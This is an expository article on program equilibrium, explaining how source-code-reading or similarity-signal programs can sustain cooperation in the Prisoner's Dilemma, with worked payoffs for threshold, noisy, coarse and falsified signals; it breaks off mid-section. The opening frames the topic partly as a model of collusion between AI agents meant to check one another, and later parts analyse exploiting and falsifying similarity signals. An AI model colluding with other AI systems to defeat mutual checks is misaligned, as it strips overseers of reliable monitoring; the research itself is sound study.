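# Cooperation between programs that are not copies: similarity thresholds, proofs and simulation

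## The game, the programs and what is compared

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. For players who meet only once, standard game theory predicts mutual defection. This prediction fails if the players hand the choice to computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Cooperation can then be stable even though the players never meet again and nobody enforces a promise. The oldest program that achieves this cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Most later research is about finding programs that can achieve it without being copies of each other.

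In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, the Carnegie Mellon University researcher Caspar Oesterheld gives the most literal reason to care about this game, which is that organisations may let AI systems decide for them and publish the code. The resulting cooperation need not be good for anyone else. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a model of collusion between AI agents whose job is to check one another.

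### The payoffs

The game's payoffs depend on a single number G, which is greater than 1. Each player chooses between cooperating, which gives the other player G, and defecting, which gives themselves 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) writes the game in this form, and setting G = 3 produces the table in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

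| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Other papers differ only in the constant. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) both use G = 2.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

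A player's expected payoff in this game is G times the probability that the other player cooperates, plus the probability that the player defects. The gain from defecting is therefore the same whether the other player cooperates or defects. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas it can differ, because the general definition, as Duclaux and colleagues state it, requires only that T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone.

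### Programs that read each other

In the program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, possibly a random one, and the players collect the payoffs from the table. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*. He took the idea from John von Neumann, who had pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare.

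The programs have to halt and give an answer. Tennenholtz guarantees this with a programming language that has no loops. Oesterheld also allows a default, such as counting a program that never halts as defecting.

The two simplest programs ignore their input: CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 1 against a program that defects regardless. Reading source code therefore leaves the old bad outcome in place and adds new ones beside it. The copy-only program supplies the best-known addition:

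```
input: the opponent's source code
if the opponent's source code is identical to this program's source code:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Oesterheld credits the program to four authors: R. Preston McAfee in an unpublished paper of 1984, Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in a book of 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. Howard learned of McAfee's result only as his own article was going to press, so at least the first two worked independently. Howard called the program MIRROR, and Critch calls it IsMeBot. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called it CliqueBot, which is now the usual name.

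Howard wanted to make sense of an old argument for cooperating, which Anatol Rapoport had discussed in the 1960s. The argument is that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. It is hard to say what "the same" means for people, but one can check whether two programs are the same. Howard also had to show that a program can recognise its own text, since it cannot contain a complete quotation of itself. His solution is a two-part program whose second part is a quotation of the first. To test an opponent, the program checks that the opponent's first part matches the quotation and that the rest is that same first part in quotation marks. The article includes a working version in BASIC.

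Two copy-only programs form an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 submits the copy-only program. If player 1 submits the same text, both programs cooperate and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1. Any deviation therefore lowers player 1's payoff by at least 2. The copy-only program is also never exploited, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only with its own text, which cooperates back.

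Howard illustrated the advantage with an imaginary tournament of five DefectBots and five copy-only programs, in which every entrant plays every other once. With his payoffs (G = 2), each DefectBot scores 9 and each copy-only program scores 13. With G = 3, each copy-only program scores 17.

### One character is enough

If the second player adds a space somewhere in the program, each program finds that the two texts differ and defects. Both players get 1, although both wrote a program to cooperate with programs like their own.

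Almost any edit has this effect. Critch gives the example of a changed comment, and points out that a C++ version and a Python version will defect against each other. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld imagines one author who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Howard had seen from the start that extra spaces would split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect on everyone else, over differences that he called minute. The players can avoid this if they agree on a text beforehand, but programs that different people write at different times will hardly ever match.

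A program could cooperate with any opponent whose text is on a list. Barasz and colleagues find this brittle, because someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the code could vary. Nakayama later generalised Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing" one, which cooperates with a class of similar programs as well as with itself. These changes let a program cooperate with more partners, but someone still has to decide which partners qualify.

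### What equality of texts can support

Comparing texts is fragile, but when the texts match it can support a wide range of outcomes. Tennenholtz proved this with a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result about the range of outcomes that equilibria can support. He showed that for every feasible, individually rational payoff, some program equilibrium delivers it. A payoff is feasible if some strategies, possibly random ones, produce it. It is individually rational if it gives each player at least what that player can secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, because a hostile opponent defects and the best reply is to defect too.

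The proof extends the copy-only program. All players submit the same text, which contains a part for each player and a punishment against each player. Each program looks up which player it acts for. If the other texts match its own, it plays that player's part, so identical programs can act differently. If one player's text differs, it plays the punishment against that player.

The outcomes can be quite unfair. In an example from the AXRP interview, the common text has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate 60% of the time. With G = 3, player 1 expects 1.8 and player 2 expects 3.4. Player 1 cannot improve on this, since any other submission would give them at most 1. In general, if the players cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the outcome is individually rational exactly when p₁ ≤ 3p₂ and p₂ ≤ 3p₁. Player 2 could therefore cooperate as rarely as one time in three against a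 player who always cooperates, which leaves player 1 with 1 and player 2 with 3⅔.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the theorem covers only payoffs the players can produce by randomising independently, without a shared coin. This condition excludes no payoffs in this game, because the effects of the players' choices add up, so expected payoffs depend only on each player's probability of cooperating.

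Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues count having so many equilibria as an obstacle to cooperation in its own right. If one player submits a text for the even split and the other submits a text for the 60% deal, the texts differ and both players get 1.

### Three ways of not being a copy

Programs can differ in their text but behave identically, as DefectBot in Python and DefectBot in C++ do. When most authors call a design robust, they mean robust to this kind of variation. The forum post *Loebian cooperation version 2* describes the goal as cooperating with similar implementations of one algorithm regardless of coding style or comments.

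Two versions of the copy-only program do not meet this description. The version with the extra space cooperates with itself and defects against the original, and the original does the reverse. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the two orderings of the if-statement also behave differently against the same opponents. A rule of "cooperate with whatever behaves as I do" would therefore not make the two versions cooperate. One could compare behaviour only against opponents that ignore program text, but one would then have to define those opponents, and the definition might be circular. Filan thought that one simple program might serve as a starting point for the definition.

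A difference in actual behaviour is harder to judge. Oesterheld says in the interview that it is unclear how a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, and whether the program should defect every time. A tolerant program keeps cooperation from breaking down over a small difference, but it also lets the opponent defect occasionally without retaliation.

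Programs can also differ in how they decide. Threshold programs cooperate when a measured difference between the two programs is small enough. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two authors with the same aim might easily pick different methods. The copy-only program defects against all of these, as Oesterheld notes for the proof-based and simulating designs.

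Nobody has turned "robust" into a formal solution concept that covers all three approaches. Oesterheld recalls that a game theorist at a conference poster found this strange. The closest thing to a shared principle is that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not how its code looks. Cooper and colleagues see it as an advantage of simulation that it treats two programs the same if they act the same.

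### How much retaliation is enough

The copy-only program punishes every deviation with certainty. That is more than an equilibrium needs. Take two programs that are sure to cooperate with each other, so that each player gets G. One player switches to a program that defects, and the other player's program answers with defection with probability q. The defector collects 1 for defecting, and still receives G whenever the answer fails to come. The expected payoff is 1 + G(1 − q), against G for staying put. The switch does not pay if

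1 + G(1 − q) ≤ G, which means q ≥ 1/G.

With G = 3, a retaliation rate of one third is enough, and with G = 10, one tenth is enough. Defecting gains 1 and retaliation takes away G, so punishment can be less reliable when cooperation is more valuable. (For a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition is q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).) The one-third rate agrees with the bound in Oesterheld's equilibrium result. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, which must be at least one third, so ε can be at most two thirds.

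The 1/G condition rules out only outright defection. For example, a program might work out how often its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if that is at least half of the time. It always defects against DefectBot, so q = 1 and the condition holds. But a player who submits a program that cooperates exactly half of the time expects 3 + ½ = 3.5, which is more than 3. To deter deviations of every size, a program's probability of defecting has to rise by at least d/G when its opponent's rises by d. This has to be checked separately for each design.

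The value of q also depends on which defecting program the player submits, and a player will look for one that the opponent's program still cooperates with. Oesterheld remembers an early tournament in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he recalls it, contained the words and defected anyway, so against those entrants q was 0. Howard drew a parallel with the "green-beard effect" in biology, where a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards others who have it. Mutants with the label but not the altruism can exploit the other carriers. In the copy-only program the label is the entire text, so no program can carry the label and behave differently. Any design that accepts more than its own text needs another protection against such imitators.

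Four questions therefore apply to any such design: how much variation in the opponent it tolerates, which outcomes it can support in equilibrium, who can exploit it, and what happens when its information about the opponent is noisy or coarse. With perfect information, the copy-only program tolerates no variation, its extended form supports every outcome covered by the folk theorem, and nobody can exploit it.

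Imperfect information changes the last of these answers. Suppose each copy-only program has an independent chance e of mistaking a copy for a stranger, but never mistakes a stranger for a copy. Each player's expected payoff is then 3(1 − e) + e = 3 − 2e, or 2.8 when e is one tenth. Any other submission still earns at most 1, so the equilibrium still holds, but in 9% of games a given program cooperates while its copy misreads it and defects. Coarse information would do more damage. If the program saw only the length of the opponent's code, a DefectBot with enough blank lines to match would get 4 against it every time.

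## Programs that cooperate when a measured difference is small

Code length is a poor signal because a player can write a defecting program of the same length. A number that depends on how the programs behave would be harder to fake. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues designed a game that uses such a number. Each player submits a program, as in the program game, but neither program receives the other's source code. Each receives only a difference signal, a single number that measures how different the two programs are, and cooperates or defects based on it. The two programs may receive different numbers, and the numbers may be noisy.

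The motivation is that agents often have partial information about each other, while full access to another agent's source code or neural network weights is often unrealistic. The copy-only program still works with partial information, since it needs only a signal that is 0 for identical programs and 1 for all others. It is less obvious whether a program that accepts larger differences can also be part of an equilibrium.

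The players know how the signal works when they choose their programs, so they are in an ordinary strategic situation. Nobody has to settle whether it is rational to cooperate with one's own copy, which philosophers dispute. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said that how to reason when others can read your mind is a very hard philosophical question. He thought that taking the perspective of the people who submit the programs was a surprisingly successful way around it.

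### Without noise, players undercut every positive threshold

A threshold program cooperates if the difference signal is at most its threshold θ, and defects otherwise. In the simplest version of the game, players can submit only threshold programs, so each player picks a number. The signal is the gap between the two numbers, |θ₁ − θ₂|. Two programs with the same threshold receive a signal of 0, no matter how much their code differs.

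Suppose player 1 picks a threshold of 1 and player 2 picks 0.4. Both programs receive a signal of 0.6. This is below player 1's threshold, so player 1's program cooperates, but above player 2's, so player 2's program defects. With G = 3, player 2 gets 4 and player 1 gets 0. If player 2 had also picked 1, both would have got 3.

Player 2 can undercut any positive threshold θ by picking a lower number t, which makes the gap θ − t. Player 1's program cooperates if the gap is at most θ, which is true when t is at least 0. Player 2's program cooperates only if the gap is at most t, which is true when t is at least θ/2. So if t is at least 0 but less than θ/2, player 1's program cooperates and player 2's program defects.

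Two programs with unequal positive thresholds still cooperate with each other if neither threshold is more than twice the other. For example, programs with thresholds of 1 and 0.6 cooperate. But this pair is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would do better by lowering its threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. Player 1 could then lower its own threshold to 0.1, and player 2 could go lower again.

The undercutting stops only when the thresholds reach 0. A program with threshold 0 cooperates only if the gap is 0, so it is equivalent to the copy-only program. The only equilibrium with full cooperation is the one in which both programs use a threshold of 0.

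The programs that exploit a threshold of 1 resemble it fairly closely and would cooperate with their own copies. DefectBot, which always defects, does not break the higher thresholds. In this game it has a negative threshold, such as −0.1. Its gap from a threshold of 1 is then 1.1, so the other program defects too. Every threshold program defects against DefectBot with certainty in the same way, and so satisfies the 1/G condition.

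### Uniform noise makes a positive threshold stable

With noise added, each program receives the gap plus its own random amount between 0 and ε, with every value in that range equally likely. The noise can only make programs look more different than they are, and a program facing its copy can receive any reading from 0 to ε.

A program with a threshold θ between 0 and ε cooperates with its copy with probability θ/ε. If both players pick the same θ and G = 3, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2θ/ε, which rises from 1 at θ = 0 to 3 at θ = ε.

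Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that for G ≥ 2 this game has only two kinds of equilibrium. Either both thresholds are 0 or lower and both programs always defect, or both players pick the same threshold, which is greater than 0 and at most ε.

To see that equal thresholds are an equilibrium, suppose both players have picked θ and player 1 considers lowering their own threshold by d. The two thresholds would then differ by d.

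- Player 2's program now cooperates if d + noise ≤ θ. Its probability of cooperating falls from θ/ε to (θ − d)/ε.
- Player 1's program now cooperates if d + noise ≤ θ − d. Its probability of cooperating falls from θ/ε to (θ − 2d)/ε.

Lowering player 1's threshold by d affects player 1's program twice, because it also raises the signal. It affects player 2's program only through the signal. Player 1 gains 2d/ε from defecting more often and loses G·d/ε because player 2's program also defects more often, so player 1 benefits only if G is less than 2. Once d reaches half of θ, player 1's program never cooperates, so lowering the threshold further doesn't help player 1 and still reduces player 2's cooperation.

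Raising the threshold does not help player 1 either. If player 1 raises it from θ to θ + d, player 1's program cooperates if d + noise ≤ θ + d. The d's cancel, so it cooperates exactly as often as before. Player 2's program receives a higher signal with an unchanged threshold, so it cooperates less, which leaves player 1 worse off.

No other pair of thresholds is an equilibrium, and there are three cases to check:

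- If the thresholds differ and the lower one is between 0 and ε, the player with the higher threshold gains by coming down to match. That player's program cooperates as often as before, and the other program cooperates more.
- If both thresholds are above ε, the player with the higher one (or either player, if they are equal) cooperates for certain. By dropping to ε, this player can defect some of the time while the other program cooperates for certain.
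- If one threshold is positive and the other is 0 or negative, both programs always defect. The player with the lower threshold gains by matching the higher one.

The requirement that G be at least 2 matches the test for small deviations in the previous section, where a program's probability of defecting had to rise by at least 1/G of the rise in its opponent's. Here the program's probability rises by half as much as its opponent's, which is enough when G is 2 or more. If G = 1.5 and both players choose the threshold ε, each gets 1.5. A player who lowers their threshold to ε/2 always defects, while the opponent still cooperates half of the time, so the player gets 1.75. Cooperation must therefore be more valuable for threshold programs to support it than for copy-only programs that read source code, which support it for every G above 1.

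Noise helps by removing the margin between the readings copies produce and the threshold. Without noise, two copies with a threshold of 1 receive a signal of 0, which leaves a margin of 1, so an opponent can move some distance away before the other program reacts. With noise up to ε and a threshold of ε, copies already produce readings right up to the threshold, so even a small gap pushes some readings over it. A threshold above ε brings the margin back. If ε = 1 and both players have a threshold of 1.5, a player who drops to 1 still meets certain cooperation but defects half of the time, for a payoff of 3.5. In both versions of the game, the threshold that supports full cooperation is therefore the highest reading that a copy can produce.

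The amount of noise makes no difference, because doubling ε and both thresholds leaves every probability unchanged. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of noise between 0 and 100,000, which still allows full cooperation. But the noise needs an upper limit, and other noise distributions can give much worse results.

### What a mismatch costs

Let ε = 1 and G = 3, and suppose player 1 picks 1 and player 2 picks 0.9. The gap is 0.1. Player 1's program cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9, and player 2's program if it is at most 0.8. Player 1 expects 3 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.5, and player 2 expects 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9. Two copy-only programs with a difference this small would get 1 each. The same calculation for other choices by player 2 gives:

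| Player 2's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 80% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Both players' payoffs fall gradually as the thresholds move apart, but not equally. Until player 2's threshold reaches 0.5, each step down lowers player 1's payoff five times as much as player 2's. At 0.5, player 2's program always defects, while player 1's still cooperates half of the time. Player 1 then gets 0.5, which is less than DefectBot would guarantee. So opponents can exploit a threshold program, and the equilibrium guarantees only that they earn less by doing so than by matching its threshold. This deters a player who wants a high payoff, but it doesn't protect against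 one who picks the wrong threshold by mistake or wants to do harm.

On AXRP, Oesterheld left open how to treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. In the threshold game, the answer is to defect half as often as that opponent does. With the payoffs above, a player that lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.975 defects 5% of the time and faces defection 2.5% of the time, so it gets 2.975 and the other player gets 2.875. But the ratio of one half comes from measuring difference as the gap between thresholds, and there is no argument that it is the right amount of punishment in general.

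Mismatched thresholds are not disastrous for the players, but they are not an equilibrium. If player 1's threshold is 1 and player 2's is 0.9, player 2 would gain 0.1 by raising its threshold to 1, and player 1 would gain 0.3 by lowering its threshold to 0.9, which would give both players 2.8. If both adjusted at once, they would swap thresholds and still be mismatched.

A player who is unsure of the other player's threshold is better off erring on the low side, although this is worse for the other player. With the same numbers, if the other player has picked 0.9, picking 1 lowers the player's own payoff by 0.3 compared with matching. If the other player has picked 1, picking 0.9 lowers it by only 0.1. For any G above 2, guessing too high by d reduces it by G·d, and guessing too low by d reduces it by (G − 2)·d, as long as the programs stay within the range where both sometimes cooperate.

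Still, agreeing on a number is much easier than agreeing on a program's exact text. Two authors can use different languages and never see each other's code, and their programs will cooperate fully if both use the threshold ε. They also have a good reason to choose ε without talking to each other, because both get more from a higher shared threshold, up to ε, and so agree about which of the many equilibria is best.

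### What the signal has to measure

The threshold game assumes an instrument that can read the programs' thresholds. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that the 2023 work assumes a credible difference signal and leaves open how to construct one.

Filan worried that similarity-based cooperation is too cliquish. People don't generally aspire to cooperate only with those who are very similar to themselves. He imagined two players who are both willing to cooperate but have different plans for what to do if cooperation breaks down, and hoped that they would count as similar under a good signal.

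Oesterheld replied that the signal has to measure similarity in how the players approach the game, so knowing that they have the same hair colour is useless. A general measure such as shared source code may not be enough either, because two programs with 99% of their code in common may differ in the part that decides whether to cooperate. He thought the signal must at least compare what the programs do when they face a similar opponent. Filan's two players would count as similar on that measure, since their plans differ only for dissimilar opponents.

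However, CooperateBot also cooperates with similar opponents, so this minimal signal would not distinguish it from a program that punishes defectors. Replacing a punishing program with CooperateBot would not lower its owner's payoff as long as the opponent stayed the same, but the opponent could then defect without being punished. The cooperative equilibrium exists, but the payoffs give a player no positive reason to keep the punishment in the program.

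The signal also has to depend on the program that makes the decision. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues contrast their game with tag-based cooperation, studied in models of evolution. Suppose each player submits a label from 1 to 100 and a rule for responding to the other player's label. In every equilibrium both players defect, because a player can keep the label and change the rule. Simulated populations sustain some cooperation in such models, but it is never stable. A group that shares a label and happens to cooperate grows until defectors with the same label take it over. By then, another cooperative group may have formed around a different label.

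They also think that Howard's comparison with the green-beard effect is misleading. Natural selection can favour helping another organism that carries the same gene, even if that organism has no choice to make, because helping spreads the gene. In the difference-signal game, a player whose opponent had no choice to make would have no reason to help, because cooperation there depends entirely on what the other program would do otherwise.

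### With a free choice of signal, every individually rational outcome is possible

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also ask which outcomes are possible if the signal can be any function of the two programs, not just a sensible measure of their difference. They also broaden threshold programs, which can now take one action when the signal is at or below the threshold and another when it is above. Either action can be random.

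The folk theorem for threshold programs covers the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's theorem for programs that read source code. For any individually rational pair of strategies, some signal and some pair of threshold programs produce those strategies in equilibrium. No other pair of strategies can result in equilibrium, whatever the signal.

The construction is simple. Suppose the aim is for player 1 always to cooperate and for player 2 to cooperate two thirds of the time. With G = 3, player 1 expects 2 and player 2 expects 3⅓. The players submit these programs:

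```
player 1: if the signal is at most 1/2, cooperate
          otherwise, defect

player 2: if the signal is at most 1/2, cooperate with probability 2/3
          otherwise, defect
```

The signal is 0 for this pair of programs, in this order, and 1 for every other pair. If both players submit the intended programs, both programs receive 0 and carry out the plan. If either player submits anything else, the signal is 1 and the other player's program defects, so the deviating player gets a payoff of at most 1. In other games, the programs would respond to a signal of 1 with whatever action holds the deviating player to the lowest payoff.

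A player can always submit a program that ignores the signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such program, DefectBot, guarantees a payoff of at least 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than 1, because that player would switch to DefectBot.

This construction needs no noise and only two possible readings, and both players always get the same reading. One bit of information can therefore support everything that full access to source code can, provided that someone can choose what the bit indicates.

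That proviso matters because the signal in the proof hardly measures difference. The signal is 0 for the two intended programs, although they behave differently, and 1 for two copies of player 1's program, although they behave identically. In effect, the signal is a list with one approved pair of programs on it, and whoever wrote the list has already chosen how the players will divide the gains. In Tennenholtz's proof, the plan is in a text that both players submit, whereas in this proof most of it is in the signal.

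Oesterheld told Filan that the way the proof obtains these equilibria is "very non-natural". In some games, these equilibria can be worse than every Nash equilibrium of the game without programs. This can't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting and mutual defection also gives each player 1.

### When copies look most similar, the best equilibrium is even

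A second theorem restricts the signal so that it behaves more like a real measure of difference. It rests on these assumptions:

- The game is symmetric, so it looks the same from either player's position.
- Payoffs add up, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Each action contributes a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. A general Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies only if T − R = P − S.
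- The signal is symmetric. It doesn't matter which player submits which program, and neither player's reading is better than the other's.
- Copies look most similar. No program is more likely to produce a low reading against a given program than that program's own copy is.
- High readings are uninformative. A player can look as different as possible to the other program while still choosing (almost exactly) any action.

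Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, any equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated by another gives both players the same payoff. One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it is better for one player and at least as good for the other. If an undominated equilibrium exists, neither player can therefore get a higher payoff in any other equilibrium.

The proof is easiest to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 3. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the players cooperate in some equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff is 3p₂ + 1 − p₁, and player 2's is 3p₁ + 1 − p₂. If these payoffs differ, the player who cooperates more is worse off. Suppose this is player 1, so p₁ > p₂.

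Player 2's program must be at least as cooperative at low readings as at high ones. Otherwise, player 1 would gain by submitting a program that looks as different as possible and defects, which the last assumption allows. Now suppose player 1 submits a copy of player 2's program instead. Copies get the lowest readings, so player 2's program cooperates with some probability p′ ≥ p₂. Because the signal is symmetric, player 1's copy also cooperates with probability p′. Player 1 then expects 1 + 2p′, which is at least 1 + 2p₂. Player 1's old payoff was 3p₂ + 1 − p₁, which is less than 1 + 2p₂ because p₁ > p₂. Player 1 therefore gains by copying, so the uneven outcome was not an equilibrium.

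The same thing would happen to the two-thirds deal under a more natural signal. Player 1, who always cooperates, gets 2. If copies received a reading of 0, player 1 could submit player 2's program instead. Both would then cooperate two thirds of the time, and each would get 2⅓. The folk theorem's signal prevents this by giving copies a reading of 1. The theorems do not conflict. Every individually rational division has a signal that supports it, but an uneven division that no other equilibrium improves on needs a game or a signal that breaks one of the assumptions above.

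A small asymmetry in the signal is enough to make the outcome uneven. Suppose both players submit the copy-only program, written as a threshold program with θ = ½. Player 1 always gets a reading of 0 for a copy, but player 2 mistakenly gets a high reading one time in ten. Player 1's program then always cooperates, while player 2's cooperates 90% of the time. Player 1 expects 2.7 and player 2 expects 3.1. Neither can do better by switching programs, because any other program would get at most 1. Player 2 does better despite having worse information, because player 1's program still cooperates when player 2's defects by mistake. Player 1 can't fix this by copying player 2's program, because the programs are already identical.

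The assumption that payoffs add up is more restrictive, because it concerns the game itself and a better signal can't make it hold. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players who cooperate must also play a game of Chicken. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both insist, both get 0. A signal that shows whether both programs cooperate can deter defection, but it doesn't determine who yields. One equilibrium favours player 1, another favours player 2, and no equilibrium is better for both.

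Filan thought the theorem's conditions on the signal were relatively weak, whereas Oesterheld called the conditions as a whole "quite strong". The Prisoner's Dilemma used here automatically meets the conditions on the game, so only the conditions on the signal need to be checked. In most other games the payoffs do not add up in this way, so the theorem does not apply.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees equal payoffs but not full cooperation. Two players who always defect also get equal payoffs, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the signal is, because both players can ignore it. In the game with uniform noise, the players get equal payoffs at every shared threshold up to ε, but they get 3 each only at ε.

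Oesterheld agreed with Filan that having more options can hurt here, because programs that receive only a symmetric measure of similarity avoid the lopsided deals that full access to source code allows.

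## Noisy, coarse and falsified difference signals

Full cooperation in the threshold game depended on noise in which every error between 0 and ε was equally likely and no error was larger than ε. A real instrument for comparing programs might occasionally be far off, report only round numbers, or be open to tampering. The appendices of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* change the signal in some of these ways while keeping the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

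### The shape of the noise matters more than its size

Doubling uniform noise makes no difference if players also double their thresholds. The same holds for any noise distribution, so every equilibrium has a counterpart when the noise is scaled up or down.

This works only because the difference between two programs has no upper limit. If no two programs could differ by more than 1, noise of up to 100,000 would hide every difference, and a player could defect with almost no consequence.

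The shape of the noise is another matter. If player 1 lowers a shared threshold θ by d, player 2's program stops cooperating when the noise falls in the slice from θ − d to θ. Player 1's program stops cooperating in that slice and also in the one below it, from θ − 2d to θ − d. Player 1 therefore gains the probability of both slices and loses G times the probability of the upper one. The cut does not pay if

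probability of the lower slice ≤ (G − 1) × probability of the upper slice.

With uniform noise the slices are equally likely, which is why G had to be at least 2. Now take G = 2 and noise that has a single peak and can take any value, such as normal noise. The upper slice has to be at least as likely as the lower one for every d. This is true if and only if θ is at or below the peak, where the probability is still rising. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which both players pick the same threshold, no higher than the peak. Normal noise is below its peak half the time, so two copies cooperate at most half the time. Each player then gets at most 1.5, compared with 2 under uniform noise.

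The cap of one half is specific to G = 2, where a small cut in the threshold barely fails to raise a player's payoff under flat noise, so the slightest downward slope makes the cut worthwhile. The comparison of slices works for other values of G too. With G = 3 and normal noise, the highest stable threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and copies cooperate almost 96% of the time. Above that level, small cuts don't raise a player's payoff but large ones do. At a threshold of 2 standard deviations, each player gets 2.95. A player who drops to 1 standard deviation cooperates half of the time and meets cooperation 84% of the time, for a payoff of 3.02. With G below 2, small cuts raise a player's payoff at every threshold, and normal noise supports no cooperation.

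The table gives the highest rate of cooperation between copies in any equilibrium. Exponential noise is most often close to 0, and larger errors are steadily less likely.

| Noise | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Normal | 50% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Exponential | 0% | 75% | 98.8% |

The first row and the 50% figure come from the paper, and the other entries follow from comparing the slices. For exponential noise, the cap is 1 − 1/(G − 1)².

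Only the uniform row reaches 100%, because uniform noise has an upper limit. If the noise has no upper limit, it will sometimes exceed any threshold. Cooperation is then certain only if both players submit CooperateBot, in which case either of them would switch to DefectBot. Unbounded noise therefore rules out full cooperation for every G. Judging by the table, the loss can be tiny when cooperation is valuable, and large when it is worth only about twice what defecting brings.

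### Coarse readings

A signal that always gives the same reading supports only mutual defection, because the programs have nothing to respond to. The folk theorem's single bit was enough because it picked out one intended pair of programs. An ordinary instrument with limited resolution would give nearby programs the same reading, so it matters which programs it groups together.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues do not work through such a case, but it is easy to do so in the threshold game without noise. Suppose the signal reports the gap between the thresholds in steps of 0.1.

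If the signal rounds down, the only equilibria are those in which both programs always defect. Suppose player 1 picks a threshold of 0, which without rounding amounts to the copy-only program, and player 2 picks −0.05. The gap of 0.05 is rounded to 0, so player 1's program cooperates. Player 2's program always defects, because no reading is ever below 0, and player 2 gets 4. A higher threshold does not help player 1, because for any threshold of 0 or more, player 2 can pick a slightly negative one that keeps the rounded gap within player 1's threshold. If player 1 picks 0.17, for instance, player 2 can pick −0.02, and the gap of 0.19 is rounded down to 0.1.

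If the signal rounds up, every gap above 0 becomes at least 0.1, and only programs with identical thresholds get a reading of 0. Any shared threshold below 0.1, including 0, is still an equilibrium with full cooperation, but programs with different thresholds in this range don't cooperate. For example, programs with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.06 get a reading of 0.1 and defect against each other.

Rounding the gap between thresholds to the nearest step creates an equilibrium in which programs with different thresholds cooperate, which this game doesn't have without rounding. Gaps below 0.05 now become 0, so a program with threshold 0 is exploitable again. But a program with threshold 0.07 cooperates only if the reading is 0, which means that the other threshold must be above 0.02. Every program in that range also cooperates when it gets a reading of 0, so no program can get 4 by exploiting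 it. Two players who pick 0.06 and 0.09 get 3 each, and neither can do better.

Coarseness is thus harmless, and even useful, if all the programs that pass as copies would cooperate when given that reading. It makes cooperation fail if one of them always defects. In the threshold game, the line between cooperating and always defecting is at 0, and rounding down always allows a program just on the defecting side to pass as a copy.

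### Falsified readings

In another variant of the game, each program gets the usual reading, the gap plus uniform noise, with probability p. Otherwise it gets a reading of 0, however different the programs are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues interpret this as manipulation. Each player tries to make the other's program get a reading of 0, as if it faced a perfect copy, and succeeds with probability 1 − p. They assume that nobody ever learns of a failed attempt, so both players always try.

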